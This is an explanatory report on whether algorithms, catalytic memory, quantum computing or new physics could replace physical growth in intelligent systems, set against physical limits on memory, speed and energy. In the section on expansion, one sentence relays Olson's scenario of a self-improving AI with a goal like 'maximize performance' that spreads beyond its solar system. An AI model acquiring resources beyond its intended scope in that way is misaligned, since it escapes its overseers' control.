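# Whether New Forms of Computational Complexity Could Replace Physical Growth in Intelligent Systems

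## The question and the ideas it rests on

An intelligent system is anything that solves problems by processing information, such as a brain, a computer program, or a civilization together with its machines. All known examples are made of matter and run on energy, and the usual way to make them more capable has been to add more of both. Capability means the range and difficulty of the problems a system can solve, and physical expansion means growth in its mass, volume or energy supply. Whether capability can keep rising without physical expansion is an open question. The answer would help show how much further AI can go on existing hardware and whether an advanced civilization would have any reason to spread through its galaxy.

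A computer fills a cabinet of one cubic metre, weighs half a tonne and draws ten kilowatts, and none of these figures may rise. Its owner could still install a better program, or swap the chips for denser ones that fit more memory into the same space. The owner might also find a way to compute in memory that already holds files, or replace the whole machine with a quantum computer of the same size and weight. Or the owner could wait for physicists to discover an effect that no one has yet thought of using. Any of these might make the computer more capable, but it is harder to tell whether any could keep doing so, as buying more cabinets can.

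### Why systems add hardware

One reason to buy the second cabinet is to add workspace, the physical memory and processors a system computes with. The unit of memory is the bit, which takes one of two values, so a memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible configurations. If a program's intermediate results outgrow the memory, it must either discard some and recompute them later, which takes extra time, or fail.

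The other reason is robustness, a system's ability to keep working, or to survive, despite errors, breakdowns and disasters. Vallstrom (2026), in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*, calculates how extra copies of a system improve the odds of success. If each copy achieves some outcome with probability *p*, and the copies succeed or fail independently, then the chance that at least one of *n* copies achieves it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 90%, two copies give 99% and three give 99.9%. Each added copy raises the chance of success by less than the one before, but still cuts the remaining risk of failure by a factor of ten. The formula doesn't hold when copies can fail together, as when two are in the same cabinet and one fire could destroy both.

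Software that reduces the need for computing hardware need not reduce the need for backup hardware. A more efficient program may do the work of ten machines on one, but it will still be lost if that machine holds the only copy and is destroyed.

### Two meanings of complexity

Computational complexity is the amount of a resource that solving a problem requires, and how that amount grows with the size of the problem. Structural complexity is how intricate a state or an object is. People call both "complexity", and confusing the two makes the question look much easier than it is.

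There are several measures of structural complexity. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes one called logical depth, which is roughly the number of steps the shortest program for producing some data takes to run. The digits of π are deep, because a short program can produce them but must run for a long time. Periodic data are shallow, and so are random data, whose shortest program does little more than print them out. For quantum systems, Brown, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Complexity, action, and black holes*, measure a state's complexity by the smallest number of elementary operations, or gates, needed to produce it from a simple reference state. Aaronson (2016), in *The Complexity of Quantum States and Transformations*, considers how many operations it takes to prepare a given state alongside the traditional question of which yes-or-no problems a quantum computer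 can solve in reasonable time.

The two meanings are easy to confuse because preparing a state is itself a task, and the state's structural complexity is the amount of resources that task requires. But the resources needed to make something are a poor guide to what it can do.

Black holes show how different the two can be. Brown and colleagues expect the structural complexity of a black hole's quantum state to grow steadily while its mass stays the same, and to level off only after a time of around e^S, where S is the black hole's entropy, a measure of how many internal arrangements it has. Black holes therefore seem to fit the question, since the complexity of a sizeable one would grow for an extremely long time without any added matter. Brown and colleagues also conjecture that black holes are the fastest computers in nature, in the sense that nothing with the same energy carries out gates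 faster, but they add that this "does not mean that a black hole can beat you at chess". To get a chess move out of a black hole, a player would have to encode the position in whatever falls in and decode the answer from the radiation that comes out. For a generic problem, Brown and colleagues expect the encoding and decoding to take at least as much computing as solving the problem directly.

### How costs grow

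A computational resource is anything whose supply limits computation. The two standard resources are time and memory. On a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, time is the number of steps and memory is the number of tape cells the machine writes to. Blakey (2013) argues in *Complexity-Style Resources in Cryptography* that ordinary digital computers need no others, but that optical, chemical or quantum machines may also consume less familiar ones, such as precision. *Ray tracing* (2014) adds energy, mass and material cost to the list.

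The most important factor is how fast resource use grows as inputs get larger. If A(*x*) is the amount of a resource that a machine needs for input *x*, the complexity function A\*(*n*) is the largest value of A(*x*) over all inputs of size *n*. Polynomial growth means A\*(*n*) rises no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. Exponential growth multiplies the amount needed by a constant factor each time *n* rises by one, as 2ⁿ does. In *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices*, Broersma, Stepney and Wendin (2017) call problems easy if they need polynomial resources and hard if they need exponential time or memory. Other problems are impossible, meaning no ordinary computer could solve them with any finite amount of time or memory. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops.

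The table gives running times for a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

| Problem size *n* | *n*³ steps | 2^(n/2) steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 0.03 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 33 microseconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 1 second | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |

The growth rate in the last column limits both physical expansion and its possible substitutes. If a method needs 2ⁿ steps, doubling the hardware raises the largest solvable *n* by one, and using a thousand machines instead of one raises it by about ten. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) considers a computer with 10²⁰ processors and calls it "peanuts" against problems with hundreds of thousands of variables; by the same arithmetic, it would raise *n* by about 66. Energy use also grows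 exponentially, as Broersma and colleagues point out, and reducing the energy per step only postpones the problem. A resource that only replaced hardware gram for gram would therefore help little, while one that lowered the growth rate would help far more. For example, going from 2ⁿ to 2^(n/2) steps doubles the size of problem that a machine can handle in a given time.

Many practical problems appear to belong in that last column. The NP-complete problems are a large family of puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a salesman can visit every city on a list within a given distance. A fast method for any one would give a fast method for all. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial method exists, but no one has proved it. Even if they are right, the table does not set a limit on intelligence, because it describes worst cases and exact answers. *Complexity no Bar to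 AI* also objects that arguments that use growth rates to conclude AI will be weak ignore constant factors and the large benefits that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

### Four things that could pass for a new source of growth

The simplest candidate is a better algorithm on an ordinary computer, which requires no new hardware or physics. Finding a name in an unsorted list of a million can mean reading all of them, but about twenty comparisons are enough if the list is in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky gives a biological parallel in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he writes that most of the difference between the two species is almost certainly in the algorithms.

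A stranger candidate is reusing memory that is already occupied. In catalytic computing, a program works in memory full of other data and restores every bit at the end. *Understanding Robust Catalytic Computing* (2026) traces the idea to a 2014 paper by Buhrman, Cleve, Koucký, Loff and Speelman. *Computing over Data Streams using Catalytic Space* (2026) calls such memory usable but non-consumable. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst speeds up a reaction without being used up.

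Known physics also allows computers that work differently from ordinary ones, mainly quantum computers. These can factor large numbers in a polynomial number of steps and search 2ⁿ possibilities in about 2^(n/2) steps (the middle column of the table). Aaronson reports a proof that no quantum method can search faster unless it exploits some structure in the problem.

New physics is the most open-ended candidate. Current quantum theory is linear, which roughly means that the parts of a quantum state evolve without influencing one another. Abrams and Lloyd showed that a small departure from linearity would let a computer solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time if it made no errors. Aaronson doubts that the scheme would work with errors, since the operation that amplifies a faint signal can also amplify a small error. Hypercomputation, a hypothetical form of computation that solves problems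 no ordinary computer can, also falls into this category.

These candidates need different kinds of evidence. A proof can establish what a better method or borrowed memory can do. A quantum computer must also work in the laboratory, and a computer based on new physics can't be built until an experiment finds the effect it would use.

### A test for a new resource

Telling a new resource from an ordinary improvement requires a more exact test than "it would make the computer better". The following test is this report's own, though its last two conditions draw heavily on the ground rules in Aaronson's survey, which are to quantify every relevant resource and to respect all known physics.

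1. With mass, volume, energy and running time fixed, the resource makes new problems solvable.
2. The gain keeps growing, instead of coming once.
3. The gain remains after a full count of costs that have moved elsewhere, such as precision, preparation and error correction.
4. It is possible to build.

The first condition includes running time because time can substitute for hardware. One processor can do the work of a thousand if it runs a thousand times as long, so a small machine with unlimited time would otherwise meet the condition. The black hole does not meet it, because its growing complexity makes no new problem solvable.

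The second condition is the most open to dispute. A program that runs twice as fast provides one doubling, and installing it again next year won't provide another. Yudkowsky replies that in a sense all gains are one-time, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that it still seems unjustified to expect inventions to stop at any particular point. That is fair, and a long run of separate discoveries could resemble steady growth for a long time. But meeting the condition requires some reason to expect the next gain beyond the fact that there was a previous one.

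Most of the exotic proposals fail because they need resources that are easy to overlook. In principle, someone could start a computer on a hard problem, fly off at nearly the speed of light and come home after one year of travel to find that the computer had run for a million years. Relativity allows this, but the ship needs about a million times its own rest energy to reach that speed, and Aaronson notes that an exponential gain in computing time takes an exponential amount of fuel. Analogue computers, which store numbers as lengths, angles or voltages, need high precision instead. Each further bit stored in the angle of a dial means setting and reading the dial twice as finely, so a hundred bits demand an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁰. Blakey defines the precision a machine needs on a given problem as one divided by the size of the set of all input and output errors it can tolerate,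 rounded down. Robustness is also part of the test, because a gain that survives only with more error correction or more spare parts still requires extra hardware.

Any new form of computation must also be possible to build. According to folklore, soap films solve a hard geometric problem, finding the shortest network that connects a set of points, by settling into their lowest-energy shape. Aaronson tried this with two glass plates, copper rods and a tub of soapy water. With three or four pegs, the film usually found the best network. With more pegs it often did not, and dipping the same arrangement twice could give different answers. Hypercomputers are even less feasible. One popular design halves the time taken by each successive step, so that it finishes infinitely many steps in a finite time. In fewer than 150 steps, the time per step would shrink to the Planck time, about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴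 seconds, and most physicists think shorter intervals have no meaning. Broersma and colleagues examined a range of claims that unconventional machines can solve impossible problems, or NP-complete ones in polynomial time, and found that all of them rely on at least one unphysical resource. No one can test whether a machine could be built on an undiscovered effect, so new physics remains only a possibility for now.

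### Four views

Writers divide roughly four ways on the question. Some hold that growth eventually needs more matter, energy or space, because physics limits the memory and speed that a given mass and volume can supply. Others expect advanced intelligence to grow inward, through density, efficiency or organization. Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018) relays one reason from the physicist Frank Wilczek, which is that light travels only about an inch between two steps of a 10-gigahertz computer, so fast thinking works best in a small space. Yudkowsky and others argue that better methods can bring large gains on existing hardware. A fourth group holds that some computational resources are still undiscovered, since the known laws of physics may not be all the relevant ones.

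## The view that growth in the end needs matter, energy or space

The first of the four views starts from physics. An object of fixed size and energy has a finite number of distinct states and can move between them only so fast. Capability on fixed hardware therefore has a limit, and a system that reaches it can improve only by adding hardware. The argument is strong because it covers even algorithms nobody has written and machines nobody has invented, as long as they obey the known laws of physics.

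### A fixed memory runs out of states

In a deterministic machine, the current configuration of the memory determines the next one. If such a machine has *N* bits of memory and runs without input, it must return to an earlier configuration within 2^*N* steps, because only 2^*N* configurations are possible. It then repeats the same sequence of configurations forever.

A machine with *N* bits of memory that reads a stream of new data need not repeat itself, but it can keep only *N* bits about everything it has read. Memory also limits how far the machine can improve by rewriting its software. It can hold at most 2^*N* different programs, and on any fixed measure of capability at least one of them scores highest. Once the machine is running that program, further rewriting cannot raise its score.

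The ceiling can still be extremely high. With *N* = 300, enough for about 38 characters of plain text, the number of configurations is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Today's supercomputers perform nearly 10¹⁸ operations per second, according to Perkowitz in *The physics of novel computation*. A machine stepping through the configurations at that rate would need about 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to visit them all, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. So no real computer is in danger of running out of states. But a 300-bit machine can't hold even one paragraph of text, so it would run out of workspace long before it had to repeat a configuration.

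A bounded system with bounded energy has a finite number of fully distinct states, meaning states that a measurement can tell apart with certainty, even though the positions and angles of real objects vary continuously. Margolus (2011), in *The maximum average rate of state change*, explains why. Finer patterns require higher frequencies, which require more energy. The counting argument therefore applies to any physical object, including a brain.

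### How much information a region can hold

The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981, puts a number on this. If a region of radius *R* contains energy *E*, the information *I* in it, measured in bits, satisfies

*I* ≤ 2π*ER* / (ħ*c* ln 2),

where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a review of what physics allows very large computers to do, outlines the reasoning. Limited room and limited energy restrict the positions and momenta that the contents can have. Quantum uncertainty then prevents anyone from dividing that range into arbitrarily small cells, because nothing could distinguish one cell from the next. A finite range made of cells of finite size contains a finite number of cells.

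Matter of mass *M* has energy *Mc*², so the bound becomes about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by the mass in kilograms and the radius in metres. Sandberg calculates that a proton could hold at most 44 bits. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold at most about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

At constant density, doubling the radius raises the bound by a factor of 16, because the mass grows eightfold and the radius twofold. But a large enough sphere of any given density collapses into a black hole, so very large systems have to be less dense.

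### How fast a system can change

To carry out an operation, a computer has to move from one state to another that is distinguishable from it. A quantum state is a combination of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy. The state becomes distinguishable from its earlier self only after the parts have drifted far enough out of step, and with little energy they drift slowly. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, turned this into a strict bound. If *E* is a system's average energy above the lowest it could have, the change takes at least

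*t* = πħ / 2*E*,

so the system can make at most 2*E*/πħ such changes per second. That is about 6 × 10³³ per second for each joule. For a system that passes through a long series of distinct states, instead of flipping between two, the maximum is half as high.

Rearranging a computer's parts does not raise the maximum number of operations it can perform per second. Lloyd shows this in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* by adding up the limits for all the logic gates. A gate with energy *E*₁ performs at most 2*E*₁/πħ operations per second, a gate with energy *E*₂ at most 2*E*₂/πħ, and so on, so the limit for the whole computer depends only on its total energy. If a thousand gates share the energy of one gate equally, each runs a thousand times more slowly.

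### The energy cost of erasing information

The third limit is the heat released by erasing information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which turns two possible states into one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. Rolf Landauer concluded in 1961 that erasing a bit at temperature *T* releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

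For a cabinet that draws ten kilowatts, this allows at most about 3.4 × 10²⁴ erasures per second. It also limits how densely anyone can pack fast components. Sandberg considers a molecular computer with 10¹² bits in each cubic centimetre, all switching 10¹⁵ times per second. If every switch erased a bit, each cubic centimetre would give off 2.8 million watts and vaporize.

Cold machines pay less per bit. At 3 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space, the cost is about a hundredth of what it is at room temperature. But a refrigerator in a warm room cancels the saving. Even an ideal one needs about 74 joules of work to remove one joule of heat from a device at 4 kelvin, which brings the total back to the room-temperature minimum. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that runs at −269 °C on an estimated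 five times the minimum energy. Its claimed advantage over today's chips is a millionfold before cooling and considerably smaller after it. (A patient civilization could avoid the refrigerator by waiting for the universe to get colder.)

Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, which a computer doesn't have to do. In reversible computing, every step gives a different output for each input, so the machine could run backwards and recover what it started with. Adding two numbers loses information if only the sum is kept, but keeping one of the numbers as well makes it possible to recover the other by subtraction. A standard building block is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. Applying it twice restores the original bits. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as 1 only when the first two are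 both 1, which is the logical operation AND. Combinations of Toffoli gates can compute any logical function without erasing information.

Reversible computing requires extra memory. Sandberg reports that a program taking time *T* and memory *S* has a reversible version that takes time proportional to *T* and memory that grows no faster than *S* × *T*^*a*, where *a* can be any positive number, however small. A reversible machine still needs some energy to correct errors and to interact with an outside world whose changes it cannot reverse. It is also fully subject to the limits on memory and speed.

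### A one-kilogram computer at the limits

Lloyd combined these limits by asking what a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could do if only the laws of physics limited it. He called it the "ultimate laptop".

He calculates the speed by converting the whole mass into energy, *E* = *mc*² = 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The Margolus–Levitin bound then gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

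To get the memory, he counts the ways of sharing out that energy among particles in a one-litre box. This gives a much tighter limit than Bekenstein's:

*I* = (4 / (3 ln 2)) × (π²*rV* / 30ħ³*c*³)^(1/4) × *E*^(3/4),

where *V* is the volume and *r* depends on how many kinds of particle are available. With light alone, the result is 2.1 × 10³¹ bits. If the computer used all of them, each bit could flip about 10¹⁹ times per second.

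Unlike the headline numbers, the formula supports the case for expansion by showing how memory grows with volume and energy. For a machine already at the limit, doubling the volume alone adds 19% to the memory, doubling the energy alone adds 68%, and doubling both doubles the memory. Compressing the machine reduces its memory. If the kilogram were compressed into a black hole, it would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, but its memory would shrink to 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits.

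Lloyd's ultimate laptop is impractical. All its matter has become radiation at about 600 million kelvin, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Removing its errors would take around 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. He also gives a more modest figure for ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and if each stored a bit and took part in 10¹⁵ operations per second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Much faster switching would take more energy than chemical bonds can withstand, so a computer made of molecules would begin to break up.

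### How far away the limits are

*How far can we push computing?*, an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, compares present technology with these limits. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), the largest gap is in speed, at roughly 35 orders of magnitude. The gap in energy is much smaller, as today's chips use less than a million times the Landauer minimum.

A gap of 35 orders of magnitude leaves room for about 116 doublings (log₂(10³⁵) ≈ 116). At Moore's law's historical pace of one doubling every two years, these would take about 230 years. If Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is the limit, about 80 doublings remain. Energy per operation can halve at most about 20 more times unless computers become reversible. A one-terabyte drive holds 8 × 10¹² bits, and a kilogram of matter storing one bit per nucleus would hold about a trillion times as much, which leaves room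 for about 40 doublings of memory.

The past pace of improvement in computing is no longer a safe guide to the future. *What's next for computing?* (Koomey, 2026) presents data on processors up to 2025 that show Moore's law slowing. According to the MIT Technology Review article, the trend in power consumption that let chips shrink without running hotter has ended. But these trends describe what engineers have achieved. Lloyd called Moore's law "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature", and its slowing is not evidence that chips are near a physical limit.

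### Why a system at its limits would expand

Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, states most directly that once a civilization has reached the fundamental limits of technology on its home world, it can increase its capabilities only by gathering more resources and coordinating their use. He imagines self-copying probes spreading in all directions at close to the speed of light, followed by a civilization that uses the matter they reach. He speculates that one purpose could be to build a brain a billion light-years across.

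Olson accepts that many civilizations may turn inward. His model needs only a few that expand, because those few would end up controlling nearly all the resources. He thinks a single probe that can copy itself would be enough to start expanding. The expansion of the universe adds some urgency, since it is carrying distant matter out of reach. He also mentions that a civilization could expand by accident, if it built a self-improving AI with a goal such as "maximize performance" that didn't limit it to its own solar system.

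The core of the argument is hard to dispute because it is nearly true by definition. If no better design or program exists, only more hardware can help. People disagree about how soon a civilization would reach that point and whether it would still want to grow. Olson assumes that technology reaches its limits quickly compared with the billions of years his model covers. Even several centuries of doublings would be quick on that scale, so the large gap between present machines and the limits is not evidence against his assumption.

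Sandberg reaches a similar conclusion from engineering. Limits on density and speed stop designers from making a single processor ever more powerful, so growth has to come from many processors working in parallel. A civilization whose parts compete for memory and energy will keep looking for more of both. But his review also shows why a large computer differs from a small one in more than size.

One problem is that a ball produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so a bigger ball runs hotter. If it produces *P* watts per cubic metre and can survive a temperature *T*, its largest possible radius is 3σ*T*⁴/*P*, where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. A solid ball made of the ten-kilowatt, one-cubic-metre cabinets could be only about 17 metres in radius if its parts survived 1,000 kelvin, and about two metres if they survived 600 kelvin.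 Radiators or wider spacing would allow a bigger machine, but both take up more room.

Spacing things out causes the other problem, which is delay. Sandberg measures it with the ratio

*S* = length / (signal speed × time per step),

which is roughly the number of steps a part of the system can take while it waits for a signal from the far side. For the human brain, with a length of 0.1 metres, signals at 100 metres per second and about a millisecond per step, *S* is 1. For the ultimate laptop it is around 10¹⁰, because light takes so long to cross ten centimetres compared with the time a bit needs to flip. A mind that thinks at human speed could stretch over about 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. Beyond that it would have to think more slowly as a whole or leave most of the work to fast local parts, as brains already do with reflexes and perception. Olson's billion-light-year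 brain would wait a billion years for a signal to cross it. Expansion therefore adds memory and total operations much more readily than it adds speed of thought.

### When growth meets the speed of light

Expansion is also limited by the speed of light. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate when a civilization whose energy use grows exponentially would have to spread faster than light. They start with world energy use of 633 exajoules (6.33 × 10²⁰ joules) a year and let it grow at a constant rate *r*. Once the civilization uses the full output of the Sun, it has to draw on other stars. The number of stars within a radius *X* grows as *X*³, so for energy use to grow at rate *r*, the radius has to grow at rate *r*/3. The edge must then move at speed *rX*/3, which reaches the speed of light *c* when *X* = 3*c*/*r*.

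The table gives the years until demand reaches each threshold, from dividing their coefficients by the growth rate.

| Annual growth in energy use | All sunlight reaching Earth | Whole output of the Sun | Light-speed limit | Radius at the light-speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 910 years | 3,060 years | 4,360 years | 300 light-years |
| 3% | 300 years | 1,020 years | 1,340 years | 100 light-years |
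| 15% | 60 years | 200 years | 240 years | 20 light-years |

The last row needs some care because it applies the growth rate of AI's electricity use to all energy use from the start. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, AI's electricity use has grown at about 15% a year over the past five years, but it made up only 1.5% of the world's electricity use in 2024. They treat growth as an input to the model and don't predict it, and they list several things that could slow it, including energy prices and more efficient computing.

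Efficiency matters here because the calculation measures energy use rather than capability. Suppose computation grows by 3% a year and chips eventually become a million times more energy-efficient, reaching the Landauer minimum. That improvement would replace about 460 years of growth in energy use. The delay is large compared with human history, but growth would still reach the light-speed limit a few centuries later. Reversible computing could delay it further.

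After that point, exponential growth is over, and the supply of stars can grow at most with the cube of time. A civilization that doubles its radius then gets eight times the resources, which raises the largest solvable *n* by only three if a problem takes 2ⁿ steps. So over the very long run, expansion does little to help solve hard problems, even if nothing better is available.

Learning from data can be just as demanding. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, considers a system that searches for the rule behind its observations by trying out programs, shortest first. The energy it needs is proportional to 2^*H*, where *H* is the length in bits of the shortest program that captures the rule, so doubling the energy lets the system find a rule only one bit longer. By one estimate, the whole universe has performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations. Özkural concludes that even a search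 of that size couldn't be guaranteed to find a rule of more than about 400 bits from scratch. A system can get around this limit by learning in stages and building each new rule out of old ones. This improves the method rather than enlarging the machine, although what the system has learned still takes up memory.

### How firm the limits are

Some of these limits are better supported than others. The Margolus–Levitin bound follows from ordinary quantum mechanics, and Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, show that a bound combining it with an earlier one is tight, so no stricter bound of the same kind is possible. Lloyd notes that existing quantum logic gates already run at the limit, if one counts only the energy of the interaction that flips the bit. It is less clear that the theorem limits computation itself, because it restricts how fast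 a system can move between fully distinguishable states, and some later theoretical schemes use quantum memory to reduce the energy needed per elementary step to an arbitrarily small amount. Landauer's limit rests on equally solid physics but applies only to erasing information.

The limit on memory is less certain, because calculating the exact maximum for a kilogram of matter in a litre would require a complete theory of particles and of quantum gravity, which physicists don't have. Still, Lloyd's estimate is not very sensitive to what they might discover. Ten thousand times as many kinds of low-mass particles would increase the memory only tenfold, or about three doublings. The limit would disappear only if the principle that a bounded region with bounded energy has finitely many distinct states were false.

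Lloyd also says there is no guarantee that anyone will reach these limits. The practical ceiling could be many orders of magnitude lower, and a civilization would then need more matter sooner than the figures above suggest. Olson's conclusion depends on further explicit assumptions that do not follow from the bounds: advanced civilizations will not overturn known physics, self-copying probes and travel near the speed of light will prove practical, and at least some civilizations will want to keep growing.

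The physical limits also do little to explain why companies are building more hardware now. According to reporting relayed by *Media Monitor*, six of the largest cloud companies are on track to spend more than $700 billion on computing infrastructure in 2026, about twice the record they set in 2025, and are adding capacity faster than the electrical grid can supply it. The largest AI clusters, with over 100,000 chips, are outgrowing single data centres because of limits on power and cooling (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*). These companies are still dozens of doublings short of any fundamental limit on speed. They are expanding because buying more chips is currently easier than making each chip much better, and a cheaper way to improve the chips or the software could change that.

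## The view that advanced intelligence will grow inward

Writers who expect advanced civilizations to grow inward mostly accept the physical limits on memory and speed. They argue that size becomes a handicap, or brings too little benefit to justify further growth, long before a civilization has used up the matter around it. Inward growth can still use a lot of hardware, since a compact civilization may also be very heavy.

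### Smart's transcension hypothesis

The futurist John Smart takes the idea furthest. In *The transcension hypothesis*, Smart (2012) proposes that a universal process leads every sufficiently advanced civilization to use space, time, energy and matter at ever smaller and denser scales, until it ends up in something like a black hole. He calls this trend STEM compression, after the resources' initials. Centauri Dreams connects it with the Barrow scale, which the philosopher Clément Vidal uses to measure a civilization's progress by the size of the smallest things it can manipulate. The scale ends at the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, which is some 25 orders of magnitude smaller than an atom. Finer patterns take more energy, so a civilization with a fixed energy supply would have to stop long before reaching that length.

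Part of the evidence for the trend comes from Chaisson (2014), which plots the energy flowing through each unit of mass per second for many kinds of system and finds a clear rise over about 14 billion years of cosmic history. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram. A human body uses about 1.4 watts per kilogram, a brain about 14, and a half-tonne computer cabinet that draws ten kilowatts uses 20. These figures are evidence that complex systems use a lot of energy for their mass, but not that they can do without growth. A system that uses more energy per kilogram while its mass stays constant needs a larger energy supply, which is itself a form of physical expansion.

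Smart expects every civilization to follow the same path because he thinks civilizations develop much as embryos do. Identical twins differ in many details but go through the same stages in the same order. He considers any civilization that stays in ordinary space a developmental failure and expects such failures to be very rare. But embryos develop reliably because natural selection has tested their genes over many generations, and civilizations have no comparable history. In a 2021 essay, Smart suggests that the universe itself may reproduce and undergo selection, which could make the development of intelligence equally reliable, though no one has observed another universe. He also grants that there is little science to prove or disprove some related beliefs, including that postbiological life is inevitable.

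The black hole at the end of the process is hard to reconcile with known physics. Smart suggests that black holes may be ideal for computing, harvesting energy and travelling forward in time. But compressing Lloyd's one-kilogram computer into a black hole would eliminate nearly all its memory. A black hole's memory grows with the square of its mass, so one as heavy as the Sun could hold about 10⁷⁷ bits. Still, nobody inside could send out an answer, and its radiation would still be difficult to decode. A civilization just outside the black hole would travel into the future because its clocks would run slowly compared with clocks far away, but for the same reason it would complete fewer steps of computation per year of outside time.

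### Why a fast mind would stay small

Frank Wilczek, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, gives a simpler reason to expect small minds. Rough Type's *AI* quotes him as saying that effective computation involves interactions and that the speed of light limits communication. He concludes that minds trying to be both quick and coherent will stay within about three centimetres, the distance light travels in one step at 10 gigahertz. According to Centauri Dreams, he expects the most advanced minds, which he calls "quintelligence", to be quantum computers that work best in cold, dark interstellar space.

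Cold helps quantum computers because heat disturbs quantum states, but interstellar space is still too warm for many of today's designs. Superconducting quantum computers run at about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero, compared with nearly three degrees for space. An ideal refrigerator would use about a hundred times less energy to reach that temperature in space than in a warm room. Wilczek, in *Ecology of Intelligence*, expects quantum computing to take decades, if not centuries, to create a singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence.

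The three-centimetre limit applies only if every part of a mind must have up-to-date information from every other part at every step. Brains don't work that way. Jacob Cannell estimates that neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while the brain updates its decisions between 3 and 33 times a second, so each decision takes roughly 30 to 300 neural steps. With the same number of steps per decision, a 10-gigahertz mind could be between one and ten metres across. That is still small, but it would hold at least 27,000 times as much hardware as Wilczek's limit allows.

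Cannell, in *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, considers what distance would be like for a fast mind. A mind built like a brain but running on electronic circuits might think a million times faster than a human, and would live through a year in about 30 seconds. Everything else, including light, would seem to slow down by the same factor. If the speed-up is *k*, the distance is *d* and the speed of light is *c*, the delay in the mind's own time is

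delay = *k* × *d* / *c*.

London and New York are about 5,570 kilometres apart, a distance light covers in 0.0186 seconds. To a mind sped up a millionfold, that would seem to last 18,600 seconds, or about 5.2 hours. If such a mind in London asked a question of another in New York, it would experience a wait of more than ten hours for the reply, even if the other mind answered at once.

| Distance | One-way delay by the clock | One-way delay for a mind a million times faster |
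|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 1 microsecond | 1 second |
| London to New York | 19 milliseconds | 5.2 hours |
| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 15 days |
| Earth to the Sun | 8.3 minutes | 16 years |
| Nearest star beyond the Sun | 4.2 years | 4.2 million years |

Cannell compares such delays to life before the telegraph, when ideas changed faster than messengers could spread them, and languages and cultures drifted apart. A fast civilization spread across one planet might therefore split into many. At a billionfold speed-up, light would travel only 30 centimetres per subjective second (Cannell's figure is ten times too large), so even a desktop computer would be too big for a mind running on it to act as a single mind.

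Slow signals would not necessarily keep advanced intelligences at home, though. In the discussion beneath Cannell's essay, one reader points out that an electronic mind travelling to another star could slow its own clock until the trip felt short. Another argues that isolated cultures on a planet would vary so much that some would be bound to leave. A defender of the essay replies that the real obstacle is economic, because a starship would take hundreds of years to pay off, while a population of AIs at home could double every few years as hardware improved.

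That comparison holds only while hardware keeps improving, and fast minds would use up the possible improvements sooner. About 80 doublings separate today's computers from Lloyd's figure for a kilogram of ordinary matter. Cannell imagines moving to a new generation of hardware in eight hours. If each generation brought one doubling, all 80 would take less than a month. After that, adding matter would be the main way left to grow, and a return that took centuries might be the best available.

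The best size for a computer also depends on its purpose. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021) describes a design for a computer made of the dust that a dying giant star gives off. Its optimal radius is 220 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and its maximum rate is about 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second before allowing for entropy and the time its parts take to communicate. Light needs about 30 hours to travel from the centre to the edge, so the cloud would be far too slow as a single mind, but it could suit problems that split into many independent parts.

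### City-states and empire-states

A limit on the size of each mind wouldn't stop a civilization from filling the galaxy with small minds, but Ćirković (2008) argues in *Against the Empire* that it probably wouldn't want to. He contrasts two deliberately simple models. An empire-state spreads from star to star and keeps adding resources. A city-state stays around its home star, perhaps using a few neighbouring systems, and concentrates on making its activities, especially computation, more efficient. If it grew beyond a certain size, delays, limited bandwidth and noise would make it less efficient.

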